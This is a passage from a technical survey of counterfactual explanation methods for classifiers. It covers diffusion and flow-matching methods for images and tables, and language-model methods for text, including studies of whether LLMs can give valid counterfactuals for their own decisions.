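
Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to x̂, and dist is a *perceptual distance*, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. DiME adds a small L1 penalty on pixel changes. Computing the exact gradient would require going back through every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead use the noising formula, in which a change in x̂ changes zₜ by √aₜ times as much, which gives the factor 1/√aₜ.

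In a test on a small set of faces, DiME flipped 97.9% of predictions. Taking the gradient on the noisy image flipped only 19.7%, and reusing the gradient at the original image flipped 70.0%. However, DiME needs about 1,800 runs of the network for one explanation, because it starts 60 steps from a clean image and fully denoises a copy at each step.

### ACE

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, reverse the roles with ACE, in which an adversarial attack makes the change and the diffusion model cleans it. Let F(x′) be the image obtained by adding a little noise to x′ and removing it again. ACE uses a standard attack to minimise

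loss(f(F(x′)), target class) + λ d(x′, x)

In ACE, denoising removes fine-grained noise, so the attack can succeed only through changes that survive denoising, which are usually visible. ACE passes the gradient back through the denoising steps, so it uses only five.

Denoising may also alter irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the hair when the target is a smile. A second stage therefore marks the regions that changed most and runs the denoising again, pasting in the original image everywhere else at each step.

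Jeanneret and colleagues tested some of ACE's explanations without the diffusion model. Many counterfactuals that made a face "old" to the classifier added a frown, so the researchers photographed a person before and after frowning, and the prediction changed. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier treats high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of smiling. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence. These tests involved very few people, but they did not use a generative model, so they are direct evidence about the classifier.

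The second stage has no guidance from the classifier, so it can undo the flip. ACE's success rate is also uncertain. Jeanneret and colleagues report that the version with squared distance flipped 99.4% of predictions for changes of age on CelebA, a dataset of 200,000 celebrity photographs. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) recomputed the figure as 77.5% in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*.

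### Fréchet Inception Distance

Most studies measure the realism of images with the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). A pretrained network called Inception turns each image in two sets into a list of features. The FID treats the features of each set as normally distributed, with means m₁ and m₂ and covariances S₁ and S₂, and computes

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. With one feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 and 3 give an FID of 1 + 4 = 5. Lower is better, and identical sets score 0.

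In 2022, DiME had an FID of 3.17 for changing smiles on CelebA, compared with 29.4 for DiVE, an earlier method that searches a latent space. DiVE flipped only 44.6% of predictions. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran its search for longer, it flipped 92.0%, but its FID rose to 36.8. In 2023, ACE reduced the FID to 1.27. On BDD100K, a dataset of street scenes for self-driving cars, ACE had an FID of 1.02, compared with 7.94 for DiME.

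These scores compare the counterfactuals with their own originals, so a method that changes hardly anything gets an excellent FID. The ACE study therefore introduced a *split FID*, which compares counterfactuals generated from one half of the images with the other half of the images. By this measure, ACE's lead over DiME on CelebA smiles shrinks from 60% to 19% (3.97 against 4.89). For age on a higher-resolution version of CelebA, the squared-distance version of ACE beats DiME on ordinary FID but does slightly worse on split FID.

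Measures of sparsity have a similar problem. Studies of faces often use a second network to count how many attributes change, and treat a low count as good. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that if the classifier relies on several correlated attributes, an explanation that reveals all of them gets a worse score than one that reveals only the main attribute. Their alternative measures how closely the changes match the correlations between labels in the dataset. DiME does only slightly better than DiVE on this measure (2.30 against 2.36, where lower is better). But a generator can also score well by copying the dataset's correlations, even if the classifier doesn't use them.

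### DVCE

Augustin and colleagues designed DVCE to work on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. DVCE starts halfway through the noising process and runs the classifier on the one-step estimate of the clean image. It scales the classifier's gradient and the gradient of the distance to fixed lengths, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers.

With an ordinary classifier, this still changed the image very little. DVCE therefore takes a second gradient from a robust classifier and projects it onto a cone around the gradient of the classifier being explained. Let v be the explained classifier's gradient and w the robust one's. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE uses w. Otherwise it moves along the edge of the cone, in the direction

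u = cos 30° × v/‖v‖ + sin 30° × w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. For v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the direction is (0.87, 0.5). A small step that way still raises the explained classifier's score for the target class.

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with two other methods, one that changes pixels directly and one that adapts a diffusion-based image editor. They divided related classes into two groups, turned images from each group into classes from the other, and compared the results with real images of those classes. DVCE had an average FID of 17.6, compared with 25.6 for the pixel method, 27.9 for the editor and 41.5 for the unchanged originals.

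They also asked 20 machine-learning researchers to judge the images:

| Share of images judged | DVCE | Pixel changes | Image editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| to show meaningful features of the target class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| subtly but understandably changed | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

The image editor did best on realism partly because it sometimes left the original class almost unchanged. In both comparisons, the classifier being explained was itself robust, so DVCE did not need its cone projection. The results are therefore evidence for the diffusion process but not for the projection.

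### Does the helper classifier supply the visible change?

In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) object that DVCE's counterfactuals may describe the robust helper as much as the classifier being explained. They compared the two models' gradients for 100 images over 100 steps and found them more than 60° apart in 97.73% of cases, so DVCE almost always used the projection. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the result is based mainly on the robust gradient when the two differ greatly.

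The angles alone do not establish this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to 90° apart, whereas u always stays within 30° of the explained classifier's gradient. But that gradient alone produces almost no visible change, so the helper's smaller contribution could still account for most of what a person sees.

Augustin and colleagues anticipated the objection. They explained three ordinary classifiers with three different robust helpers, and changing the helper altered the images about as little as changing the random noise did. They also varied the width of the cone and chose 30° because it was narrow enough to stay close to the explained classifier but wide enough to give visible features in every image. This reply is only partly convincing. They show the helper comparison for just two starting images, and the helpers were trained similarly,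 so they may share the same features. The cone-width test even supports the critics, since cones of 15° or less often gave no visible features of the target class.

A better argument for DVCE is that, at least in a few images, it did not simply copy the features of its main helper, a robust classifier. When Augustin and colleagues explained this classifier directly, its counterfactuals for "Granny Smith", an apple variety, contained text. The text did not appear when they used the robust classifier as the helper for two ordinary classifiers.

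### FastDiME and MaskDiME

Weng and colleagues' FastDiME speeds up DiME by replacing its repeated full denoising with the one-step estimate. It also restricts changes to a mask. From halfway through the process, when the estimates are sharp enough, it marks the pixels where the estimate differs clearly from the original and restores all the others. FastDiME took 46 minutes for 1,000 CelebA images, compared with 2 hours 18 minutes for ACE and more than 12 hours for DiME.

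Researchers used FastDiME to detect *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data but are not part of what the classifier should recognise. For example, an X-ray classifier may learn to recognise pacemakers instead of enlarged hearts. FastDiME adds or removes the pacemaker, guided by a separate pacemaker classifier, and the researchers measure how much the heart classifier's prediction changes. The average change in probability was 0.36 for a classifier trained on data in which every patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker, 0.15 when 75% did, and 0.12 when half did. The classifier trained on balanced data had little reason to use the pacemaker, so a change of 0.12 suggests that the edits also affect other features of the image.

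*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the mask from the classifier's gradient. At each step, it allows changes only near the 5% or 10% of pixels where the gradient is largest. It is more than 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME. The table shows results for smiles on CelebA and includes RCSB, another diffusion method, which edits a fixed region.

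| Method | FID | Split FID | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 97.2% |
| ACE (L1 distance) | 1.27 | 3.97 | 97.6% |
| FastDiME | 4.18 | 6.13 | 99.0% |
| RCSB | 2.98 | 4.79 | 99.8% |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 3.29 | 100% |

The mask accounts for most of MaskDiME's realism. With the one-step estimate alone, only 55% of predictions flipped and the FID was 95.76. Multiplying the guidance by eight flipped every prediction but left an FID of 15.94, and adding the masks reduced this to 0.71. Some of that gain arises because the masks leave more pixels unchanged, a bias that Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

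MaskDiME is not the best method on every dataset. On BDD100K, its FID was worse than ACE's (3.19 against 1.02). On ImageNet, when converting between sorrel horses and zebras, its FID was worse than RCSB's (32.5 against 8.0), although it flipped more predictions (99.7% against 94.7%). Guo and colleagues warn that gradients are noisier when there are many classes, so the mask may cover the wrong region.

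### Diffusion on tables

Diffusion models need a different kind of noise for categorical features in a table, such as occupation, because adding a small random number to a category is meaningless. Noising instead gradually replaces each category with a random one. The classifier's gradient is also hard to use because categories don't vary continuously, and trying every combination soon takes too long.

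Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, handle this by replacing each category with a set of soft weights that add up to 1. If the model gives K categories the probabilities π₁, …, π_K, the weight of category i is

exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where the gᵢ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a *temperature*, not the noise level of the same name in DiME. Leaving out the random numbers, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the same weights at a temperature of 1, but weights of 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 at 0.25. Low temperatures are closer to a real choice but make the gradients erratic, so the method starts warm and cools down. At each step, it adds a multiple of the classifier's gradient to the log-probabilities. For numerical features it uses a guided step like DVCE's, without the robust helper. It keeps immutable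 features fixed by pasting in their original values, with the right amount of noise, at every step.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets about credit, income and law students. It produced valid counterfactuals for 94% of cases on the Adult income data and 99% on the other three, compared with 57% to 73% for Wachter's search. However, the method's average squared distance over the numerical features was 1.7 to 6 times that of Wachter's search. The other methods ran with default settings, which may explain some of their failures, such as REVISE's 58% validity on Adult.

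On the Lending Club data, the classifier relied mostly on the applicant's credit score and much less on the length of the loan. The other methods tended to leave the length alone. The diffusion method changed it too, which made the counterfactuals more realistic and more like members of the target class. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage, but an applicant could wrongly conclude that the length of the loan mattered a lot to the decision.

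### What these methods assume about data and target

The GAN methods treat an image or record as realistic if the discriminator cannot distinguish it from real data. The diffusion methods treat the output of denoising as realistic, and the amount of noise controls how far the result can move from the factual. A little noise preserves the layout but makes large changes difficult, while with more noise the model may replace details unrelated to the prediction. The masks add the assumption that the relevant features occupy a small part of the image, which fits changes to a smile better than changes to age, since age affects the whole face.

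Generative models also learn the correlations in their training data. Weng and colleagues warn that a generator used to remove a pacemaker may also remove signs of the disease. In their experiments on medical images, they tried to prevent this by training the pacemaker classifier only on patients who had the disease.

The methods also differ in how far they push an image past the decision boundary. DiME keeps guiding the image after the prediction flips. In its small test, the target class reached an average probability of 92%, compared with 65% for a version that stopped at the flip. ACE's objective also rewards higher confidence, but Weng and colleagues found that its final images had lower confidence than DiME's or FastDiME's.

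With more than two classes, these methods must be given a target class, and the choice affects the results. On ImageNet, ACE's weaker version flipped only 47% of predictions between zebras and sorrel horses. Jeanneret and colleagues think the classifier also uses the background, and argue that it makes little sense to pick a target class without knowing anything about the image.

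## Moving inputs between classes with flow matching

The diffusion methods steer each image towards the target class while they generate it. *Flow matching* trains a network to move points from one distribution to another, so a method can learn how to move inputs between classes before any explanation is requested.

The network takes a point x and a time t between 0 and 1, and outputs a velocity v(x, t). To move a point, a program solves

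dx/dt = v(x, t)

from t = 0 to t = 1, usually by taking many small steps in the direction of the current velocity. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, used this to turn noise into images. Nobody knows the right velocity at each point in advance, but they proved that a network can learn it from simple paths to individual training examples.

Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, use straight paths between examples of any two distributions. Training draws x₀ from the first distribution, x₁ from the second and a random time t, and minimises the average of

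‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖², where xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁

The best prediction at any point is the average velocity of all the straight paths that pass through it at that time. The loan example can use the autoencoder's codes, in which (1, 1) has code 1. If one training pair runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and another from 1.5 to 2.5, both paths reach code 2 at t = 0.5, with velocities 3 and 1, so the network learns a velocity of 2 there.

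Two properties of the learned flow matter for counterfactuals. With ideal training, the endpoints follow the second distribution, and paths cannot cross, because all points at the same place and time move in the same direction. Suppose refused applicants are spread evenly over codes 0 to 2 and approved ones over codes 2 to 4, and training pairs refused and approved applicants at random. Because paths cannot cross, the applicants keep their order, and each applicant's codes rise by 2. Our applicant at (1, 1), the centre of the refused group, moves to (3, 3), the centre of the approved group.

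### LeapFactual

In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply flow matching to the latent codes of an autoencoder or GAN. They record the classifier's prediction for each training image and train one network, v(z, t, c), to carry random noise to the codes of images with predicted class c. Every class starts from the same noise, so with ideal training the noise contains no information about the class, only about what varies within it, such as the slant and thickness of a handwritten digit.

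The flow can also run backwards. The algorithm combines the two directions in a *leap*:

1. Encode the factual and ask the classifier for its current class.
2. *Lift* the code towards noise by running the flow backwards under the current class, with every velocity multiplied by γ.
3. *Land* it by running the flow forwards under the target class, again multiplied by γ.
4. Decode the result and ask the classifier for a new prediction. If it is not the target class, return to step 2.

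With γ = 1, a single leap replaces all the class information and takes the loan applicant from code 1 to code 3. With a small γ, each leap changes the code only slightly, and the search would stop soon after code 2. Further leaps would have no effect, because lifting and landing under the same class cancel out. To move further into the target class, Cao and colleagues add *injection* leaps, which land with a larger γ than they lift.

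Cao and colleagues first tested the method on Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with tools for measuring the shape of each digit. The classifier assigned 98.7% of the method's counterfactuals to the target digit, compared with 94.2% for a conditional VAE and 82.8% for a gradient search in latent space. Injection raised the method's rate to 99.1%. They write that this did not compromise similarity, but the average relative change in the digit's area rose from 17% to 23%, and most other shape measures also moved further from the original.

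LeapFactual needs only the classifier's predictions in training and in the search, so it should also work with a person as the classifier. Cao and colleagues tested this using CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, as a substitute for human annotators to label generated faces as smiling or not. Of 1,024 counterfactuals, 95.7% received the target label with up to 10 leaps, and 99.3% with up to 20.

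This supports the claim that the algorithm works without gradients, but it is weaker evidence that people could replace CLIP. Training used labels for 20,000 faces, and the search needs another label after each leap. The faces also came from the same GAN that supplied the latent space, so the test did not include the harder task of encoding a real photograph.

### CounterFlow

Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, leave out the noise and move images directly from one class to another. A single network handles every pair of classes, because it receives the source class y₀ and the target class y₁ as inputs. Each training step works as follows:

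1. Choose two classes at random, and draw a batch of images that the classifier assigns to each.
2. Pair each source image with the target image whose VAE code is closest.
3. Choose a random time t and blend each pair into xₜ.
4. Update the network to reduce the loss below.

‖v − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + λt · CE(f(xₜ + δv), y₁)

Here v is the network's velocity at xₜ. The first term is the straight-path loss. The second term uses the cross-entropy CE to penalise the point reached by a short step of size δ along the velocity if the classifier does not favour the target class there. The factor t strengthens this penalty near the end of the path. Training therefore needs the classifier's gradients, which LeapFactual's training does not. To explain a new image, the method integrates the flow once, in 40 steps, without a search or a VAE.

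Sevellec and colleagues tested CounterFlow on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and ships. The method reached the requested class for 99.6% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. They measured realism with a *target FID*, which compares the counterfactuals with real images of the target class. They measured closeness with a *source FID*, which compares the counterfactuals with images of the original class.

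On CIFAR-10, CounterFlow had a target FID of 62.5 and a source FID of 117.0, compared with 115.0 and 153.4 for C3LT, a GAN method that trains a separate model for each pair of classes. CounterFlow also needed less than half as many arithmetic operations per image (1.73 billion against 3.93 billion) and a twelfth as many parameters. On MNIST, CounterFlow had the best target FID, but LeapFactual stayed closer to the source images and needed far fewer operations, about 0.9 million against 175 million.

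FastDiME reached the requested class for only 16% of the CIFAR-10 images and took about 900 times as much computation as CounterFlow. This is weak evidence about diffusion methods in general. FastDiME flipped 99% of predictions for smiles on CelebA, so turning one kind of object into another seems to be much harder for it. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists flip rates of 14% to 20% for FastDiME on three pairs of ImageNet animals, but 99.7% to 100% for MaskDiME on the same pairs.

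FastDiME was the only diffusion method in Sevellec and colleagues' comparison. They left out MaskDiME because its mask restricts changes to part of the image, DiME and ACE because they require too much computation, and DVCE because it requires a robust classifier. The images were at most 32 by 32 pixels. They say that training on ImageNet would take more computing power than they had available, and that its 1,000 classes would give the network 999,000 ordered pairs to learn.

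### What the classification loss adds

Without the classification loss, CounterFlow's validity on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 68.9%. The training images were labelled by the classifier, so a perfect flow would produce only images that the classifier assigns to the target class. The 31% that missed the target class therefore reflect errors in the learned flow. The classification loss is not enough on its own either. Without the straight-path term, validity was 48.9% and both FIDs rose above 400.

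The loss may correct some of these errors through quirks of the classifier. When Sevellec and colleagues explained an adversarially robust classifier, validity fell to 83.5%, while the target FID improved to 55.7. They suggest that a robust classifier has fewer small, meaningless directions for a gradient to follow, so an image must change more to cross the boundary. If so, some of the valid counterfactuals for the ordinary classifier may have crossed partly along such directions, as adversarial examples do. They did not test this with a second, independently trained classifier.

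### Guided flows for larger images

Flow matching can also handle larger images. CLEAR works at 256 by 256 pixels, but it uses a pretrained flow from noise to images instead of learning a flow between classes. It adds noise to the factual's latent code, then runs the flow forwards while the classifier's gradient pushes the result towards the target class.

When the gradient's push u works against the flow's velocity v, CLEAR splits u into a part parallel to v and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the parallel part. The more directly u opposes v, the more of the parallel part CLEAR removes. For v = (1, 0) and u = (−0.25, 1), it roughly halves the parallel part, giving (−0.13, 1).

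On CelebA-HQ smiles, Zeng and colleagues flipped 99.6% of predictions with an FID of 2.18. Leaving the opposing part unchanged raised the FID to 4.47, while always removing all of it lowered the flip rate to 95.6%. CLEAR ran 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and had a better FID on all five tasks in the paper, although RCSB had the best FID on the three ImageNet pairs.

### FlowCF and exact sparsity

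A flow normally changes every feature a little, which is a serious drawback for tables. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, add a second network that decides which features may change. They train the method in three stages, for classifiers with two classes:

1. Pair each refused record with its ten nearest approved records and train a flow F between them. For numerical features the flow predicts a change, and for categorical features it predicts a probability for each final category, since a blend of two occupations is not an occupation.
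2. Hold the flow fixed and train a *gate* g for each feature, with a penalty for every gate that stays open.
3. Hold the gates fixed and retrain the flow to make the remaining changes smaller.

The counterfactual is

x′ = (1 − g)x + gF(x)

During training, g can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network has a useful gradient. When explaining a prediction, the method rounds g to 0 or 1. A feature with a closed gate keeps its original value exactly, so a user can hold an immutable feature fixed by closing its gate permanently.

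All three stages also penalise invalid counterfactuals, using a hinge loss as in DiCE, so the penalty is zero beyond a set margin. FlowCF takes gradients from a *surrogate*, a second network it trains to imitate the original classifier, so it needs only that classifier's predicted labels. After training, it generates an explanation in a single step of the flow, without calling the original classifier.

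Panagiotou and Ntoutsi compared FlowCF with six other methods, using 1,000 cases from each of six datasets. On average, FlowCF changed 29% of the numerical features, while the next best method, DiCE, changed 89%. Its average numerical change was also 70% smaller than that of the next best method on that measure. Its results were less favourable for categorical features in the four datasets with both types.

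| Dataset | FlowCF validity | Numerical features changed: FlowCF, DiCE | Categorical features changed: FlowCF, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 98.6% | 25%, 77% | 49%, 1% |
| Bank marketing | 88.8% | 16%, 82% | 40%, 16% |
| Credit-card defaults | 84.1% | 21%, 90% | 28%, 18% |
| Lending Club | 97.0% | 50%, 86% | 41%, 23% |

This version of Adult has four numerical and eight categorical features, so FlowCF changed about 4.9 features per person and DiCE 3.2. On the other three datasets, FlowCF changed fewer features overall. DiCE's counterfactuals were all valid, but FlowCF failed in 16% of cases on the credit-card data, and its averages leave out failures. A bank can detect these failures by running its model on each counterfactual, but FlowCF doesn't search further to repair them.

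Closing gates can also move a counterfactual away from the data. Suppose the first stage takes our applicant from (1, 1) to (2.1, 2.1). If the savings gate closes, the result is (2.1, 1), which scores 7.3, and the bank refuses it. The third stage would then have to raise income to at least 2.33, which gives the same unusual application that Wachter's search finds under L1 distance. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi did not measure plausibility, so their tests do not show how often this happens.

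### Crossing the boundary or becoming typical

In a flow between classes, an input counts as realistic if it could have come from the training examples that the classifier assigns to the target class. This condition is much stricter than reaching the target class. The bank would approve our applicant at (2, 2), but the flow with random pairs continues to (3, 3). Distance from the approval threshold doesn't affect how far this flow moves an applicant, so it sends someone at (1.9, 1.9) to (3.9, 3.9), even though they need only 0.1 more of each feature.

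Pairing similar examples can shorten the distance that the flow moves an input. In the loan example, the nearest approved record to any refused applicant on the line lies just above (2, 2), so a flow trained on such pairs would move the applicant there. The effect is smaller for images, because even the most similar ship in a batch may look quite unlike a given frog. On CIFAR-10, CounterFlow's pairing reduced the source FID only from 125.1 to 117.0.

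The paths shown by Sevellec and colleagues are consistent with this. In most of them, the prediction flips early, and the rest of the path makes the image a more convincing example of its new class. Most of the visible change was therefore not needed to flip the prediction, and a user who sees only the final image cannot tell which part caused the flip.

Stopping at the flip would give a closer counterfactual, but possibly a less realistic one. Liu and colleagues prove that at each moment the points of an ideal flow have the same distribution as the blends xₜ. So halfway between frogs and ships, the flow's images should resemble averages of a frog and a ship. CounterFlow's intermediate images do not look obviously degraded, but this is based on a small number of examples.

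Methods that keep the image realistic throughout the search can stop early more safely. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly adjusts a noisy version of the factual and uses a flow-based model to predict a clean image after each adjustment. It stops once the target class has a probability of 0.85. On CelebA-HQ smiles, removing this stopping rule made the classifier more confident and left the flip rate at 99.9%, but the images became less realistic as measured by split FID, which rose from 17.9 to 22.9, and more unrelated attributes changed.

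LeapFactual lets the user choose how far to move an input. To measure the effects of this choice, Cao and colleagues trained a weak classifier (about 81% accurate) on 20% of a dataset of galaxy images in ten classes, and a strong one (about 85%) on all of it. They then generated counterfactuals for the weak classifier and checked whether the strong one assigned them to the same class.

| Injection leaps | Weak classifier assigns to target | Strong classifier agrees | Structural similarity to factual |
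|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 47% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 94% | 66% | 0.83 |
| 15 | 96% | 79% | 0.78 |
| 25 | 96% | 82% | 0.74 |

Without injection, the strong classifier rejected more than half of the counterfactuals. Injection made the images more typical of the target class but less similar to the original. Cao and colleagues then added counterfactuals, labelled with their target class, to the weak classifier's training data. Its accuracy rose from 81.1% to 82.4% with counterfactuals made using injection, but fell to 79.7% with those made without it. The gain is probably somewhat optimistic, because they had used the strong classifier's outputs to choose the injection settings.

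Whether the counterfactuals with injection are "reliable", as Cao and colleagues call them, depends on the question. They are better examples of the target class, which helps someone who wants to learn what galaxies in that class look like. A developer looking for the weak classifier's mistakes may learn more from the counterfactuals that only the weak classifier accepts, many of which injection removes.

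## Text counterfactuals written by language models

Words cannot be changed by small amounts, as a pixel's brightness or a person's income can. A neural classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A gradient search can shift those numbers, but the result usually does not match any word. Trying real words instead soon becomes too slow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about a million one-word substitutions and about 475 billion two-word substitutions. Most of these do not produce sensible sentences, because words depend on one another. Turning "a dog is" into "three dogs are" takes three substitutions, and making only one of them breaks the grammar.

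Language models avoid this by proposing whole edits that read naturally. The usual measure of an edit's size is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Researchers generally divide this number by the length of the text.

### MiCE

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, change a text by masking words and replacing them using T5, a language model that fills gaps in text. To prepare T5, they mask between 20% and 55% of the words in training examples, choosing those to which the classifier's score is most sensitive. They then put the label in front of the text and train T5 to restore the missing words, so that it learns to fill a gap differently for different labels.

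One of their examples is a reading-comprehension question. A letter tells Ann that the writer will meet her "at the train station", and the question asks how Ann is going to Linda's home. The classifier answers "by train". To find a version of the letter for which it answers "on foot", MiCE works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's score for each word's embedding, and rank the words by the size of the gradient.
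2. Mask a share of the top-ranked words, write "on foot" in front of the letter, and let the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Run the classifier on the results. A binary search over shares from 0% to 55% looks for the smallest share that is enough to change the answer.
4. If no version gets the answer "on foot", keep the three most promising ones and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

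The successful edit replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot" and "town" with "house", an edit distance of five words. The change to "house" looks unnecessary and may have happened only because the search had masked "town".

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews, newsgroup posts and reading questions, always targeting the classifier's second-ranked class. It flipped 100%, 99% and 92% of predictions respectively, with average edit distances of 17%, 26% and 33% of the original text. Masking random words instead reduced the flip rate on reading questions to 80% and raised the edit distance to 44%. Leaving the labels out of both training and search doubled the size of the edits to film reviews.

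The edited texts were about as predictable to a language model as the originals, which Ross and colleagues take as a sign of fluency. However, that model was T5, which is also the basis of MiCE's editor, so the test probably favours MiCE. The method also needs the classifier's gradients and took about 15 seconds per film review.

### Polyjuice

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice*, which writes edits independently of the classifier. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences, each labelled with one of eight types of edit, such as negation, insertion, deletion or a change of quantity. A user gives Polyjuice a sentence and can also specify the type of edit, or both the type and where the change should go. Given "A dog is embraced by the woman", Polyjuice replaced "embraced" with "attacked" as a one-word edit, and "A dog is" with "Three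 dogs are" as a change of quantity. Crowd workers judged that 76% to 86% of its sentences, depending on the dataset, were likely written by native speakers.

Polyjuice produces an explanation only when someone runs the classifier on its sentences and selects the informative ones. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the classifier then only filters Polyjuice's output. Wu and colleagues also keep edits that don't change the prediction. In their illustration, a sentiment classifier still gives a positive label after "great for kids" becomes "great for no one". The edited sentence exposes a mistake, though it is not a counterfactual in the sense used here. *TIGTEC* (2023) raises the further limitation that Polyjuice learns from paired examples, which many classification tasks lack.

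### Prompt, check and retry

Large language models need no such training, because a user can simply ask for a small edit that changes the label. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, add a loop around the request:

1. Give the language model the text, its current label and the target label, and ask for an edited version.
2. Run the classifier on the result, and stop if it assigns the target label.
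3. Otherwise, return the failed attempt to the language model with some feedback, and ask again, up to a fixed number of times.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, or the language model's critique of its own attempt. The table compares the version with critiques against a single prompt. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits, and the classifier was BERT, a much smaller network. In the inference task, BERT decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

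| Task | Single prompt: labels flipped, similarity | Retries: labels flipped, similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92%, 0.87 | 100%, 0.90 |
| News topics | 42%, 0.71 | 90%, 0.53 |
| Inference, editing the premise | 40%, 0.90 | 57%, 0.82 |
| Inference, editing the hypothesis | 53%, 0.93 | 68%, 0.86 |

Wang and colleagues report similarity of meaning instead of edit distance, with 1 for identical texts, so the table does not show how many words changed. The flip rate counts any change of label, so a sports article meant to become a business one counts as a success even if it ends up labelled world news. Single prompts did badly on news partly because they changed only some mentions of a name, which left the topic recognisable.

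Most of the improvement seems to come from retrying. With a smaller language model, OLMo 2 7B, a single prompt flipped 31% of the news labels. Retrying flipped 74%, both without feedback and with critiques. When the model edited premises, however, critiques raised the rate from 51% to 64%. On three of the four tasks, lists of random words worked at least as well as lists of influential words from SHAP, a standard attribution method. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language models often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing the listed words. The label the classifier gave each attempt was therefore more useful to the search than information about how the classifier had chosen it.

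Stopping at the first success also matters, because further rewriting sometimes made a valid counterfactual invalid again. Three people rated counterfactuals for ten news articles and preferred those from iFlip, but a study of this size is weak evidence.

### Models that explain their own decisions

A language model can also act as the classifier and then write a counterfactual for its own decision. Suppose it predicts that a patient with a blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have led to a prediction of low risk, and the model gives a blood pressure of 110 as sufficient. This answer is valid only if the model predicts low risk when given the altered record in a new conversation.

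Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found a way to check a language model's counterfactuals exactly. They built three small datasets, about incomes, house prices and heart disease, containing every combination of values for two to four features. The income data, for example, combine 80 ages with 24 levels of education, which gives 1,920 rows. They turned each row into a sentence and asked the model for a prediction. They could then look up the nearest counterfactual to any row and measure how much farther away the model's own counterfactual was. They used Gower's distance, which divides each feature's change by its range and averages the results, so the largest possible distance is 1.

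They tested seven models in two ways. When they asked only for a counterfactual, the answers were nearly always valid but changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave valid answers every time, but on average they overshot the nearest counterfactual by 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked what would have made a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 answered in 46% of cases with the largest house in the dataset, which had four floors and 10,000 square feet.

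When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Valid answers from o3 now overshot by an average of only 0.01 to 0.02, but that average excludes its invalid answers, and only about 40% of its answers were valid. Across all models and datasets, the share of answers that exactly matched a nearest counterfactual rose from 3% to 15%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. For Llama 3.3 70B on house prices, the trade-off between validity and small changes persisted with 20 different wordings of each prompt and three other distance measures.

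Mayne and colleagues found that unstable predictions explain little of the failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91% of Llama's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. Trouble with arithmetic may hold back some models, but o3 failed at the full task even though it always picked the closest of four candidates under Gower's distance.

The remaining explanation is that the models do not predict their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to work out what the model itself would answer. The traces often referred to the decision boundary of an external model instead. Explicitly instructing models to predict their own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its answers in another conversation.

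### Self-explanations on ordinary text

The datasets in that study are artificially small, which makes exact measurement possible but leaves open how well models do on ordinary text. A few months earlier, *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) had tested seven open models on six datasets. Llama 3.3 70B gave valid counterfactuals for 94% of film reviews, with an edit distance of 42%, and for 90% of decisions such as whether to grant someone a loan, with an edit distance of 30%.

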